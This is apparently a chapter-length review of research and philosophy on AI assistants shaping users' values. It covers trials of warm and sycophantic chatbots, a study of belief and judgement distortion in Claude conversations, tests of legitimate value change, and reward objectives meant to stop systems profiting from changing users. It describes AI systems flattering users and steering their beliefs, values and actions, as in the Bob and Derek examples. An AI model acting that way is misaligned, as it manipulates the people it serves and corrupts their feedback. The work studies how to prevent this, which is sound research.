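Approval would be a reasonable guide if the systems people liked also made them better off. Kirk and colleagues measured depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warm and cold models had the same effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who discussed emotional topics, the warm models improved mood more than the cold ones during a conversation, but that benefit also faded over the month.

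This is good evidence that a month of warmth makes little difference to the average person's psychological health. It is weaker evidence about AI use in general, because everyone in the longer trial talked to a model. To approximate a comparison with almost no use, the researchers compared them with people who had talked to the model once. A month of emotional conversations brought no improvement over a single conversation, while people who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than those who talked to the model once. People were not assigned to the two trials at random, so this comparison can't establish that the debates helped. Within the longer trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

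Luettgau and colleagues found a similar lack of lasting benefit from advice. Discussing a personal problem briefly lowered wellbeing, and at the follow-up two to three weeks later those people were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies. The one positive result was that people whose model had detailed information about them reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose model did not.

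Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in how their sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions made people feel. They say this is consistent with other trials of similar length, including the OpenAI and MIT trial by Phang and colleagues (2025) on emotional use of ChatGPT.

Chatbots can still give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared language models' answers with the most popular Reddit answers to people seeking advice about their wellbeing. The experts ranked the models' answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. This doesn't show that anyone who took the advice was better off, because the experts judged only the answers.

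Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. These trials mostly studied ordinary adults in short, supervised conversations. Luettgau and colleagues avoided the intensive use and personal crises that have caused the most concern, partly for ethical reasons. A chatbot might help or harm an isolated person much more than it does the average participant.

People found warm models more engaging and wanted more AI companionship, but were no healthier for it. This matters for the argument about optimisers because liking, wanting and wellbeing diverged without any deception or deep change of values. A hedonist can accept this as a failure of the ratings, because the health measures also concern how people feel.

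### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

Trials can show cause and effect, but only in conversations that researchers have arranged, so records of ordinary use are needed to see what people do when nobody has given them a topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The paper lists Sharma as affiliated with Anthropic, so he was studying his own company's product, using data that outsiders would have struggled to obtain. To protect privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

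They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They, too, separate values from shallow preferences. They say a conversation has disempowerment *potential* if it could lead to such a distortion, and call the disempowerment *actualised* if the distortion has happened. For value judgements, the potential is severe when a user systematically hands moral questions over to the AI, for example by telling it that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

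| What is distorted | Severe potential | Actualised distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Each kind of severe potential therefore appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates are low partly because about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software. Moderate or severe potential appeared in less than 1% of those, but in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Even at these rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

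These figures are rough. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

In conversations with at least moderate potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked for a moral verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI often called someone toxic or abusive, or told the user to leave, and users rarely objected. These users were delegating judgements, which is different from acquiring new values. A person who asks whether her partner is manipulative may already care a great deal about honesty and want help applying that value.

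To find out whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This suggests that a developer relying on user approval would not notice a problem with these conversations. It doesn't prove that people liked the distorting element, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody saw an alternative reply.

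Training on users' approval does not necessarily reproduce this pattern in full. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 prompts that might elicit disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They used these to test a preference model, which scores replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. This preference model had also been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness, so one trained only on users' approval might behave differently.

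Sharma and colleagues found no actualised distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations, but they could hardly have found any by reading conversations separately, because a single transcript rarely shows what a person valued before it began. The classifier therefore relied on signs such as regret, which it could detect only if the user expressed them in the same conversation. It did flag some cases among the rated conversations, and these had well below average approval. The team attributes the low approval to the regret that often marked such cases.

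Researchers who look for regret are more likely to find failed attempts to change someone's values than successful ones. Suppose that over six months, an assistant talks the woman in the quarrel out of caring about friendship. On any one evening, they might discuss how busy her friends are or how much she enjoys her work. By the last conversation, she would seem content and wouldn't miss anyone. To detect the change, a researcher would need to link her conversations over time and know what she cared about at the start.

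### Telling a change of values from noise

Even a record of someone's values before and after using an AI would be hard to interpret, because a person's answers to moral questions vary without any AI. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Moral Change or Noise?* by showing people pairs of imaginary patients and asking which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the number of children they supported, the years of life they would gain and how much they drank.

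In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other, and nearly always consistent when one patient was better on all but one feature.

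Suppose 100 people answer a hard moral question, talk to an AI for a week and answer it again, and 20 of them change their minds. If 15 out of 100 similar people change their minds without talking to the AI, the AI accounts for only about five of the 20. A randomised comparison can reveal the extra five, but not which people they are. Most of the 20 would have changed their minds anyway, so a changed answer is poor evidence that an AI influenced any particular person.

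Some of the variation in the kidney study was not random, because many people relied more and more on the feature they thought most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

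Unstable answers affect systems that learn from people's choices as well as studies of them. The models that the researchers trained to predict each person's answers made more errors for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were unstable, and predictions for those people also tended to get worse over time. An assistant that learns from choices can err by dismissing a considered change of mind as noise or by treating a passing mood as a new value.

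Such answers are also hard to use as evidence about values, because they can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone can firmly believe that a patient's family and chances of survival both matter, and still give the kidney to one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday. Deep values may therefore be much steadier than the kidney choices suggest. The study involved lay people judging imaginary cases over days, and it doesn't measure how quickly values change over years.

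### Lasting changes in what people care about

The trials described here followed people for about five weeks at most, and they measured attachment, advice-seeking, mood and health more than lasting values. A partial exception is intellectual humility, which many people value. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of flattery had no detectable effect on it. No one has measured whether people who talk to an assistant every day for years come to care less about friendship.

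Short trials would probably miss a gradual change in people's values. Suppose an assistant steadily weakened the value people place on friendship by 0.3 standard deviations over three years. After four weeks, the change would be less than 0.01 standard deviations. The large trial by Kirk and colleagues had a margin of error of 0.05 for emotional health, so a trial with similar precision could not distinguish this drift from no change.

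Comparing heavy users with light users could cover a longer period, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, without showing which leads to the other. Studies of values would have the same problem, because someone who already cares little about friendship may have more time to talk to a chatbot.

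Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning people to different assistants and following them for years. It would be much harder to persuade a comparison group to go without AI for that long. Without that group, a trial of two assistants could detect a difference between their effects, but it would miss the harm if both weakened people's friendships equally.

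## Which changes of values are legitimate

A long trial might show that an assistant had changed what its users care about, but that alone wouldn't show that it had wronged them. Parents, teachers, friends and novels change people's values all the time, and nobody chooses the values they start with. Newcomers to a group often begin by acting as if they share its values and end up really sharing them. If all this is acceptable, what is wrong with a machine changing people's values?

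This is the strongest objection to worrying about preference shaping, and some easy answers to it fail. An assistant's developer may profit from changing people's values, but employers also profit when their staff come to value success at work for its own sake. A system may aim to change people's values, but schools also aim to change their students' values. A machine can reach millions of people at once, which makes any wrong more serious but doesn't explain why changing one person's values would be wrong.

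A better answer accepts much of the objection. If a machine teaches someone to love music as a good teacher would, there may be nothing wrong with it. Whether the change is legitimate depends on how it comes about. People who worry about preference shaping therefore need a test that allows ordinary education and rules out manipulation, whether the influence comes from a person or a machine.

### Four cases and four tests

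Nora Ammann compares several people who all come to love jazz, so that whether a love of jazz is good or bad can't explain the difference between them. Three of the cases here are adapted from hers.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He finds a music teacher, listens attentively for months, and comes to love jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley, who enjoys folk and classical music, has no opinion about jazz until a video feed starts recommending it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed with jazz and has lost patience with the other two. Martin sees a therapist because trying to please his parents exhausts him, and after a year he cares much less about their approval.

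In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) distinguishes between adding, replacing and refining a value. Daniel adds a love of jazz to his other tastes, while Finley's new taste replaces older ones. The table compares the four cases on four possible tests of legitimacy.

| Test | Daniel's teacher | Elsa's cult | Martin's therapist | Finley's feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person can direct and correct the change | Passes | Fails | Passes if he can question the therapist and leave | Unclear |
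| The later self approves | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The earlier self approves | Passes | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| An idealised self approves | Probably passes | Fails only if the idealisation excludes such methods | Probably passes | Unclear |

### Directing and correcting the change

Ammann's test, in the first row, is that a change of values is more legitimate the more the person determines the process herself and the more she remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. Under this test, legitimacy depends only on the process, just as a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election, however bad its policies are.

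Daniel chose to study jazz and could have quit at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to her first few meetings, but the cult exploits her psychology and soon leaves her unable to control how she changes. Finley's case is less clear. The company earns money from viewing time, the feed may encourage compulsive use, and Finley never set out to learn about jazz. But closing an app is much easier than leaving a cult. Martin had a goal when he entered therapy and can quit, although his distress may make it hard to question a therapist he relies on.

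Ammann offers the test as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education. A six-year-old can't direct her schooling or leave it. One could extend the test by asking whether her schooling makes her better able to question what she has learned. Teaching her to read and argue would then pass, while a school that punished questions would fail.

Some good changes require a period when the person can't turn back. A man who wants to stop drinking might sign himself into a clinic that won't let him leave for a month. Ammann sees the appeal of such cases and accepts that her test will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She thinks that giving up the test would risk much worse outcomes.

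A more serious difficulty is that a person may still be able to stop but no longer want to. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him slightly more like a murderer. He can refuse any of them, but after each one he has less reason to refuse the next. The woman who quarrelled with her friend could likewise close the assistant on any evening. But she doesn't know how the conversations are changing her, and by the time she could tell, she no longer minds. So Ammann's test protects her only if it also requires that she understand what is happening while she still has the values that would lead her to object.

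### Approval by the later self

Later gratitude doesn't show that an influence was legitimate, because a thorough enough manipulation produces gratitude too. People often defend an unwelcome influence by saying "you'll thank me later", and sometimes they are right. Daniel is grateful to his teacher and Martin to his therapist, but Elsa is also grateful to the cult. Bruckner's test for adaptive preferences has the same flaw.

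The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines, in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has already accepted assures you that you will be very happy, and says you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you become one. Paul doubts that the friend's assurance is good evidence, because the bite may have distorted what vampires want.

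Being glad of a choice can mislead someone about whether it was the right one, even if nobody manipulated her. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, argues that someone can reasonably be glad of a choice that was not the better one, for example because she now loves a person who wouldn't otherwise exist. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a related objection to trusting what parents say about parenthood, which is that they are glad their children exist and may treat this as proof that they chose well. Harman still thinks a woman can rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what parents tell her.

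Later approval is more informative once the influence has stopped. If Elsa still loves jazz years after leaving the cult, or Finley after a month without the app, the love has at least survived without that influence. This check works only where the effects of the influence would otherwise wear off. A woman who has lost interest in friendship may not regain it after she stops using the assistant. Later disapproval is stronger evidence than later approval, because someone who objects to a change even by the values it gave her can't be objecting out of loyalty to her old ones.

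### Approval by the earlier self

A person's approval before their values change can't be a product of that change. Before joining the cult, Elsa would have refused what it did to her, and the woman in the quarrel would have refused to let an assistant talk her out of friendship.

But someone who needed her earlier self's permission for every change could hardly grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. That is wise if wealth will corrupt him, but he would also be rejecting any change that came from good arguments he heard over the next forty years. Martin would have the same trouble, because when he began therapy he wanted to go on pleasing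 his parents without getting so tired.

Paul explains why the earlier self is often a poor judge. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they fundamentally care about. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent. A childless woman doesn't know what parenthood would be like for her, or what she would care about afterwards.

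According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics reply that a woman can know a good deal about parenthood before she has a child. Someone who has looked after a much younger brother has some idea of what parents feel, and most people know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. Paul answers that someone with enough of this experience may already have been transformed. Even if the critics are right, a well-informed woman would still have to decide whether to judge parenthood by her present values or by the ones she would acquire.

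Paul is mainly concerned with choices people make for themselves. *Transformative Experiences* (2025), from 1000-Word Philosophy, leaves open whether it is wrong to cause or prevent someone else's transformative experience.

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how an earlier self can approve of growth without knowing where it will lead. In her account, people who aspire to a value act on a partial grasp of something good that they hope to understand better. Daniel can't yet hear what his friend hears in jazz, but he has a reason to keep listening, so he can endorse the learning before its result. If the test requires only that the earlier self approve of the process, Daniel passes, and Martin probably does too.

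A test that requires people to have aspired to a change would still reject some changes that seem legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that love can change people in small steps, from a smile to coffee to dinner, until decades later they have become people they could not have imagined. Few of them planned this, but it would be strange to call the change illegitimate for that reason.

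### Giving every self a vote

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between earlier and later selves in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He says that a person whose values may change should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. The present self owes some weight to future selves, who will live with the consequences, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for it. These duties limit the weights it can assign but don't determine them exactly.

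Leaving out past selves, a simple version of the idea is:

value of an option = (1 − *w*) × present self's rating + *w* × future self's rating

Here *w* is the weight given to the future self. Suppose a man considering adoption currently rates life as a parent at 4 out of 10 and life without children at 6. If he adopts, he will come to rate parenthood at 9, and if he doesn't, his ratings will stay the same. Adopting is then worth 4 + 5*w* and not adopting is worth 6, so he should adopt if *w* is more than 0.4.

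This is a plausible guide to a person's own choices, which is what Pettigrew designed it for, but it is a poor test of what others may do to her. The more completely they change her values, the easier their actions are to justify. Suppose the woman in the quarrel rates a life spent repairing the friendship at 6, now and later, and now rates a life without friends at 2. If the assistant can raise her later rating of the friendless life to 8, persuasion scores higher when *w* is more than two-thirds. If it can raise that rating to 10, *w* needs to be only more than a half.

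The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports other objections from Paul. She thinks the method treats a person's future selves too much like other people. It also requires comparing ratings that someone gives under different values, which raises the same problem of scale as adding up Bob's scores from before and after his conversion. Pettigrew offers a way to match the scales, but it is still an open question whether any such comparison succeeds.

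### Approval by an idealised self

Perhaps the right judge of a change in values is an idealised version of the person who knows the relevant facts and thinks clearly, as in informed-desire theory. This idealised self could correct mistakes about the person's motives as well as about the world. For example, someone who supports a cause mainly to impress a friend might drop it once she realises that this is her reason.

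The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to the view that such idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for each person, but came to doubt that they can provide an authoritative standard. One of his objections is that the result of idealisation is indeterminate. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would become an egoist if her idealisation included reading the novel, but might not otherwise. The facts don't settle whether the novel reveals something or brainwashes people. The order in which a person reads books and meets people might also affect which values she ends up with.

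A fully informed self might also be too strange to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers a world of tiny mirror-like machines to a world of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith would find it hard to tell whether this being had discovered something precious or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about.

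His other main objection is circularity. Someone has to choose the procedure that turns a real person into an ideal one. If the choice is based on her present attitudes, any mistakes in them will shape the procedure, and she may be torn between several procedures. If it is based on her idealised attitudes, she must already have gone through the procedure to have them. This is like choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It isn't enough for the ideal self to approve of the procedure that produced her, since a victim of brainwashing may approve of the brainwashing.

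This is especially damaging for a test of influence. If the idealisation used the methods of Elsa's cult, the idealised Elsa would approve of the cult, so the procedure has to exclude brainwashing, which requires already knowing which changes are legitimate. Carlsmith considers treating persuasion as suspect if it would have worked equally well for any message. The cult's methods would be suspect on this test, because they could presumably have taught Elsa to love polka. But so would the way people become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, and the test may miss some manipulative messages that work only because of what they say.

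Carlsmith allows that many procedures might agree in practice. But, like informed-desire theory, they would help more against false beliefs than against altered tastes.

### Whether history matters to autonomy

Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy, or governing one's own life, depends on a person's past. On structural accounts, it depends only on how her attitudes fit together now, while on historical accounts it also depends on how she came to have them.

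In the best-known structural account, from a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt held that people act of their own free will when they are moved by a desire that they want to be moved by. An addict who hates his craving doesn't act freely when he gives in to it, but an addict who is glad of his craving does, even though neither could have resisted. Awkwardly, the account implies that a person could act freely even if a manipulator had given her both the desire and her gladness at having it. Frankfurt accepted this because he thought it matters whether a person identifies with her desires, not what caused them.

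Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* contains a counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who has made herself devoted to her work through years of effort. Beth is more easygoing until brainwashers secretly give her values just like Ann's. The two women's attitudes now have the same structure, but Beth's devotion doesn't seem to be her own in the way Ann's is. Mele thinks this is because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life. John Christman's 1991 account depends instead on how a person would have responded to the process. Roughly, a person's desire is autonomous if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to it, and if nothing is impairing her ability to reflect.

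Engineered contentment supports historical accounts of autonomy. Suppose a developer tried to prevent manipulation by scoring the assistant on whether users approve of their own values as well as on how satisfied they are. The assistant could raise its score by changing both the woman's values and her opinion of them. On a structural account, she would be as autonomous as a woman who gave up on friendship through her own reflection, because only their pasts differ. A system can optimise any present mental state that a test measures, but it can't change how the person came to have it, although it might mislead people about that history.

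Historical accounts have their own problems. Everyone's first values came from influences they were too young to assess, so no account can require a wholly self-made history. Christman's condition also depends on how the woman would respond to the process, and the assistant may have changed how she would respond. Mele's condition doesn't depend on her opinion, but the assistant's conversations did not obviously bypass her reasoning, because she heard arguments and thought about them. Anyone who objects must show how the assistant misused those arguments, perhaps by hiding its aim, presenting only one side, or raising them on evenings when she was tired.

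### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. Preference change is neutral and covers any shift, including shifts caused by learning a skill or by an app's layout. They do not formally define the other two, but connect them to people's preferences about how their own preferences form.

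They also draw on guidance for people who try to influence behaviour. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Others favour influence that serves the person's interests and helps with goals she already has, and condemn "sludge", the practice of making something needlessly slow or complicated for its designer's benefit.

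Daniel's lessons meet all these standards and Elsa's cult meets none. The guidance is most useful for Finley's feed. Nobody reasoned with Finley, and the recommendations served the company, but nobody set out to overpower Finley's judgement. If the app also hid the setting for more varied music, that would be sludge, and a designer could fix it without first deciding whether the whole feed was manipulative.

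Much of this guidance mixes the question of how a person's values change with the question of whether the change benefits them. According to Franklin and colleagues, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. A user who had lost interest in all her friends might still be contented and show no such harm.

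### When protecting values prevents learning

A cautious developer might build an assistant that learns its user's values and shields those values from all influence, including its own. This could also wrong people. If such an assistant had chosen Daniel's music, he might never have heard enough jazz to love it. Ammann argues that blocking legitimate changes deprives people of the freedom to determine their own lives. Adapting an argument of John Stuart Mill's, she says that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

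Such protection could do harm. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes this is wrong and feels guilty about it. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) uses Huck as an example of someone acting on a value that he does not yet endorse or fully understand. An assistant that followed Huck's stated values would have urged him to turn Jim in.

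An AI adviser that follows whatever its user says today has the opposite fault. Lang imagines a user who told her adviser that she wanted to be a vegetarian and later asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered. When the adviser reminds her of her aim, she says that it doesn't reflect her values. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be denying it because the meal is tempting. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between original and current values the Anchoring Problem, and concedes that in the hardest cases a real change of mind and an excuse can sound almost the same.

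His solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser points out where her words, her past aims and her behaviour don't match, and she can ask it to justify its doubts. It expects better reasons for a sudden, large and poorly explained change than for a small one, but it never overrules her. By default it supports the values she endorses on reflection, while leaving them open to challenge.

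This would help in the quarrel, because the assistant would ask the woman why a friendship that mattered so much to her last year no longer does. But it might be hard on people who are still acquiring a value, because on Callard's account they can't yet fully say why it is worth having. Huck, for example, would have lost an argument about Jim. An adviser that argues better than its user could therefore hold her to her old values without forbidding anything. Lang's proposal is theoretical, and whether people would really be free to disagree with such an adviser has not yet been tested.

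### Legitimacy and welfare

A legitimate change of values can make a person worse off. Suppose Ruth comes to care deeply about animals in factory farms after years of reading and conversations that she chose herself and could have stopped. Now she is often distressed, she argues with her family at meals, and most of what she wants for the animals will never happen. A hedonist would say her life goes worse for her than before, and a desire theorist would probably agree, although Ruth would not want her old indifference back.

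A change of values can be illegitimate even if it makes the person better off. Suppose a man has hated his brother for twenty years because of an inheritance. His wife secretly gives him a drug that ends his hatred. The brothers make up and become close, and he is happier for the rest of his life. Hedonists would say that he has gained, and objective list theorists could agree because he has recovered a real relationship, though at some cost to his autonomy. But his wife changed what he cared about without giving him a chance to refuse.

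The questions of legitimacy and welfare overlap on Sumner's theory, because happiness that rests on manipulated standards doesn't fully count as welfare. But even on this theory, legitimacy is not enough for a good life, since Ruth's autonomy doesn't make her happy.

Someone who cares only about welfare still has a practical reason to examine the process. Once an assistant has changed the woman's standards, her satisfaction reports are a poor guide to whether she is better off. But a reviewer can still check the record of their conversations to see whether the assistant told her what it was trying to do, gave her the case for keeping her friend, and stopped when she asked.

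## Objectives and limits that might prevent harmful preference shaping

A reviewer who reads an assistant's conversations may find that it misled its user, but by then the user has already changed. Researchers have therefore looked for objectives that don't reward a system for changing people, and for limits on how far it may change them. Every proposal involves a trade-off, and many rely on a judgement that the system itself could influence.

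### Six ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems whose users can change. Two of them, real-time reward and final reward, can give a system an incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The other six are meant to avoid this, mostly by having a different version of the person score the system's actions.

The table shows what each would do with Bob over several steps. As before, natural Bob never wants conspiracy content, influenced Bob always does, and he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing.

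| Objective | Who scores each step | If Bob starts in his natural state | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Does nothing | Keeps showing conspiracy content |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been by then without the system | Does nothing | Shows it once more, then stops |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the system may not alter how he develops | Does nothing | Does nothing |
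| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, ignoring all later steps | Does nothing | Keeps showing conspiracy content |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Bob, each with a veto | Does nothing | Does nothing |

If the designer trusts the preferences Bob has in his natural state, an AI following any of the six objectives leaves him alone when he starts in that state. The objectives lead to different behaviour when he has already changed, and other examples reveal further faults in them.

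### Serving the initial self

Initial reward is meant to keep a system from gaining by changing someone's opinions, because her new opinions never count. Developers come close to this objective when they build a fixed model of what a person wants and train a system to satisfy that model over long conversations.

Optimising for a person's initial preferences can lock them into those preferences. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and happens to recover, the best policy under this objective is to convert him back, even though he now objects. Updating the model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants to remain one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot trained to please Charlie's initial self would encourage those habits,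 although he might otherwise have come to question them.

The model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which an assistant draws its user towards an estimate of her values, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that the assistant never updates its estimate from her starting value of 0, while her new circumstances would suit a value of 1. If she closes a tenth of the gap to 1 at each step, and the assistant closes three-tenths of the gap back to 0, the two pulls balance when:

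0.1(1 − *V*) = 0.3*V*, so *V* = 0.25

She never gets more than a quarter of the way. An assistant that updated its estimate, even slowly, would delay her without stopping her.

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the person it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. Without encouragement, he doesn't pursue it. His assistant could motivate him to, but once he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

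The objective scores every step by Derek's initial preferences, and he initially wants to be a poet. The assistant therefore does best by pushing him into poetry and encouraging him to stay there. Living as a poet turns him into someone who doesn't want to be one, so the assistant has changed his preferences even though the objective ignores such changes. As a poet, Derek scores each step at −10. Fifty steps would total −500 by the preferences he holds at the time, without lowering the assistant's score.

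The assistant keeps Derek working at poetry after he has lost the ambition. A defender could say that he got what he asked for, since he was willing to be unhappy for the sake of poetry. Unlike Derek, some people do stand by such ambitions through years of misery. Carroll and colleagues think it is undesirable to make someone constantly unhappy for a goal that he has given up, though they don't claim that Derek's present feelings settle the matter. They also show that the person's later scores can be arbitrarily low.

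### Serving the self who would have developed anyway

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for the way people change on their own. It scores each step by the preferences the user would have had by then without the system. If those preferences could have developed in several ways, it weights each possibility by its probability. For example, if a teenager would have lost interest in horror films by seventeen without the recommender, a recommender trained this way would gain nothing by prolonging that interest, because its later choices would be scored by the preferences of someone who had lost it.

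This objective doesn't reward a system for helping people become better than they would have become alone. If a heavy drinker would have kept drinking without the system, it is still judged by his preferences as a drinker. The objective also fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant, he would have kept wishing to be a poet, so the preferences used for scoring are the same as before, and the assistant pushes him into the same unhappy life. Clickbait passes for a similar reason. Without the system, its user would never have become disillusioned, so only her trusting self scores the clickbait, and she likes it.

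Constrained real-time reward handles such cases by forbidding influence. The person scores each step by the preferences she has at the time, but the system may use only policies under which she develops exactly as she would have if it had done nothing. This rule would stop Derek's assistant from making him a poet and would also prevent Bob's conversion.

In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy this rule permits is to do nothing. A cognitive state in their model includes beliefs, so even telling the woman in the quarrel that her friend has been ill could break the rule if the news changed how she judged what happened next. A tutor or therapist would be of little use under this rule, because people go to them in order to change.

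### Ignoring the future, or trusting one self

A designer could try to limit influence less directly by making the system myopic, so that it optimises only for the present step. This prevents long campaigns of persuasion, but a single step can still change someone, as clickbait does. Myopia also rules out much of what people want help with. If writing to her friend would give the woman an anxious evening but lead to a reconciliation a month later, a myopic assistant would ignore the reconciliation and suggest watching a film instead.

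Privileged reward does the opposite and uses one version of the person to judge everything, because the designer believes this version is right. It can be a version the person has never been. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition as an example. Under it, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Laukkonen and colleagues object that people's ideas of flourishing may never settle into one coherent answer.

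This objective is sound if the designer chooses well, but choosing requires deciding which values are legitimate, and the tests for legitimacy give conflicting results. Even a good choice may not prevent unwanted influence. If a designer decided that Derek's ambition expressed his true self, the assistant would again make him a poet who hated poetry.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability to avoid having to choose between selves. The rule is that no self the person could become may prefer that the system had done nothing:

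expected total under the policy, as θ scores it ≥ expected total under inaction, as θ scores it, for every possible θ

Doing nothing always meets this condition, so the proposal adds a second one to get more from the system when possible. The system should use a policy that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every self would welcome or at least accept, which the constraint on real-time reward does not.

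A system can't get around the rule by changing the person, because everyone she could become already has a veto. That makes the rule the hardest of the six to manipulate, but it also makes agreement rare. Natural Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the system must not show him any. Diana's scores are the same as his, so the AI trainer must not get her to exercise, even though she would have been glad of it.

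Even selves that only manipulation could produce have a veto. Suppose the woman in the quarrel would score help with a letter to her friend at 5, or at 0 if she had lost interest in friendship. Both versions of her accept the help. But if an assistant could have spent months teaching her to hate the friend, one of her possible selves scores the help at −5. The rule then forbids it, even though no assistant has tried to teach her this.

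Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They respond to the problem of excessive caution by saying that if every useful action harms some possible self, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran think that a standard that recommends inaction so often is trivial, and that designers can't avoid deciding which changes count as improvements.

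The examples in the comparison are small, and each shows only that a given objective can go wrong somewhere, so they don't prove that every objective must fail. But Carroll and colleagues also made the task easier than it is by assuming that the designer knows exactly how the person scores everything and how those scores will change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help their friends and children acceptably without having solved the problem. An AI system might also help people acceptably, even if nobody can define the best way to treat someone whose preferences change.

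### Limits based on meta-preferences

The selves in these examples can score what a system does, but they can't directly say how they would like to change. Carroll and colleagues name this as a limitation. Kanwal and Tran's proposal centres on such meta-preferences. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only through policies that satisfy five conditions.

Five limits might prevent a system from shaping a person's preferences in harmful ways. The first, inner coherence, requires that the system not create too much conflict among her passing wants, practical goals, idea of who she is, and lasting values. For example, someone who works long hours to support her family may find that the work is damaging the family life it was meant to support. The second, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back at the end. The third limits how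 far the system may move her preferences. The fourth, epistemic integrity, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not grow. The fifth requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

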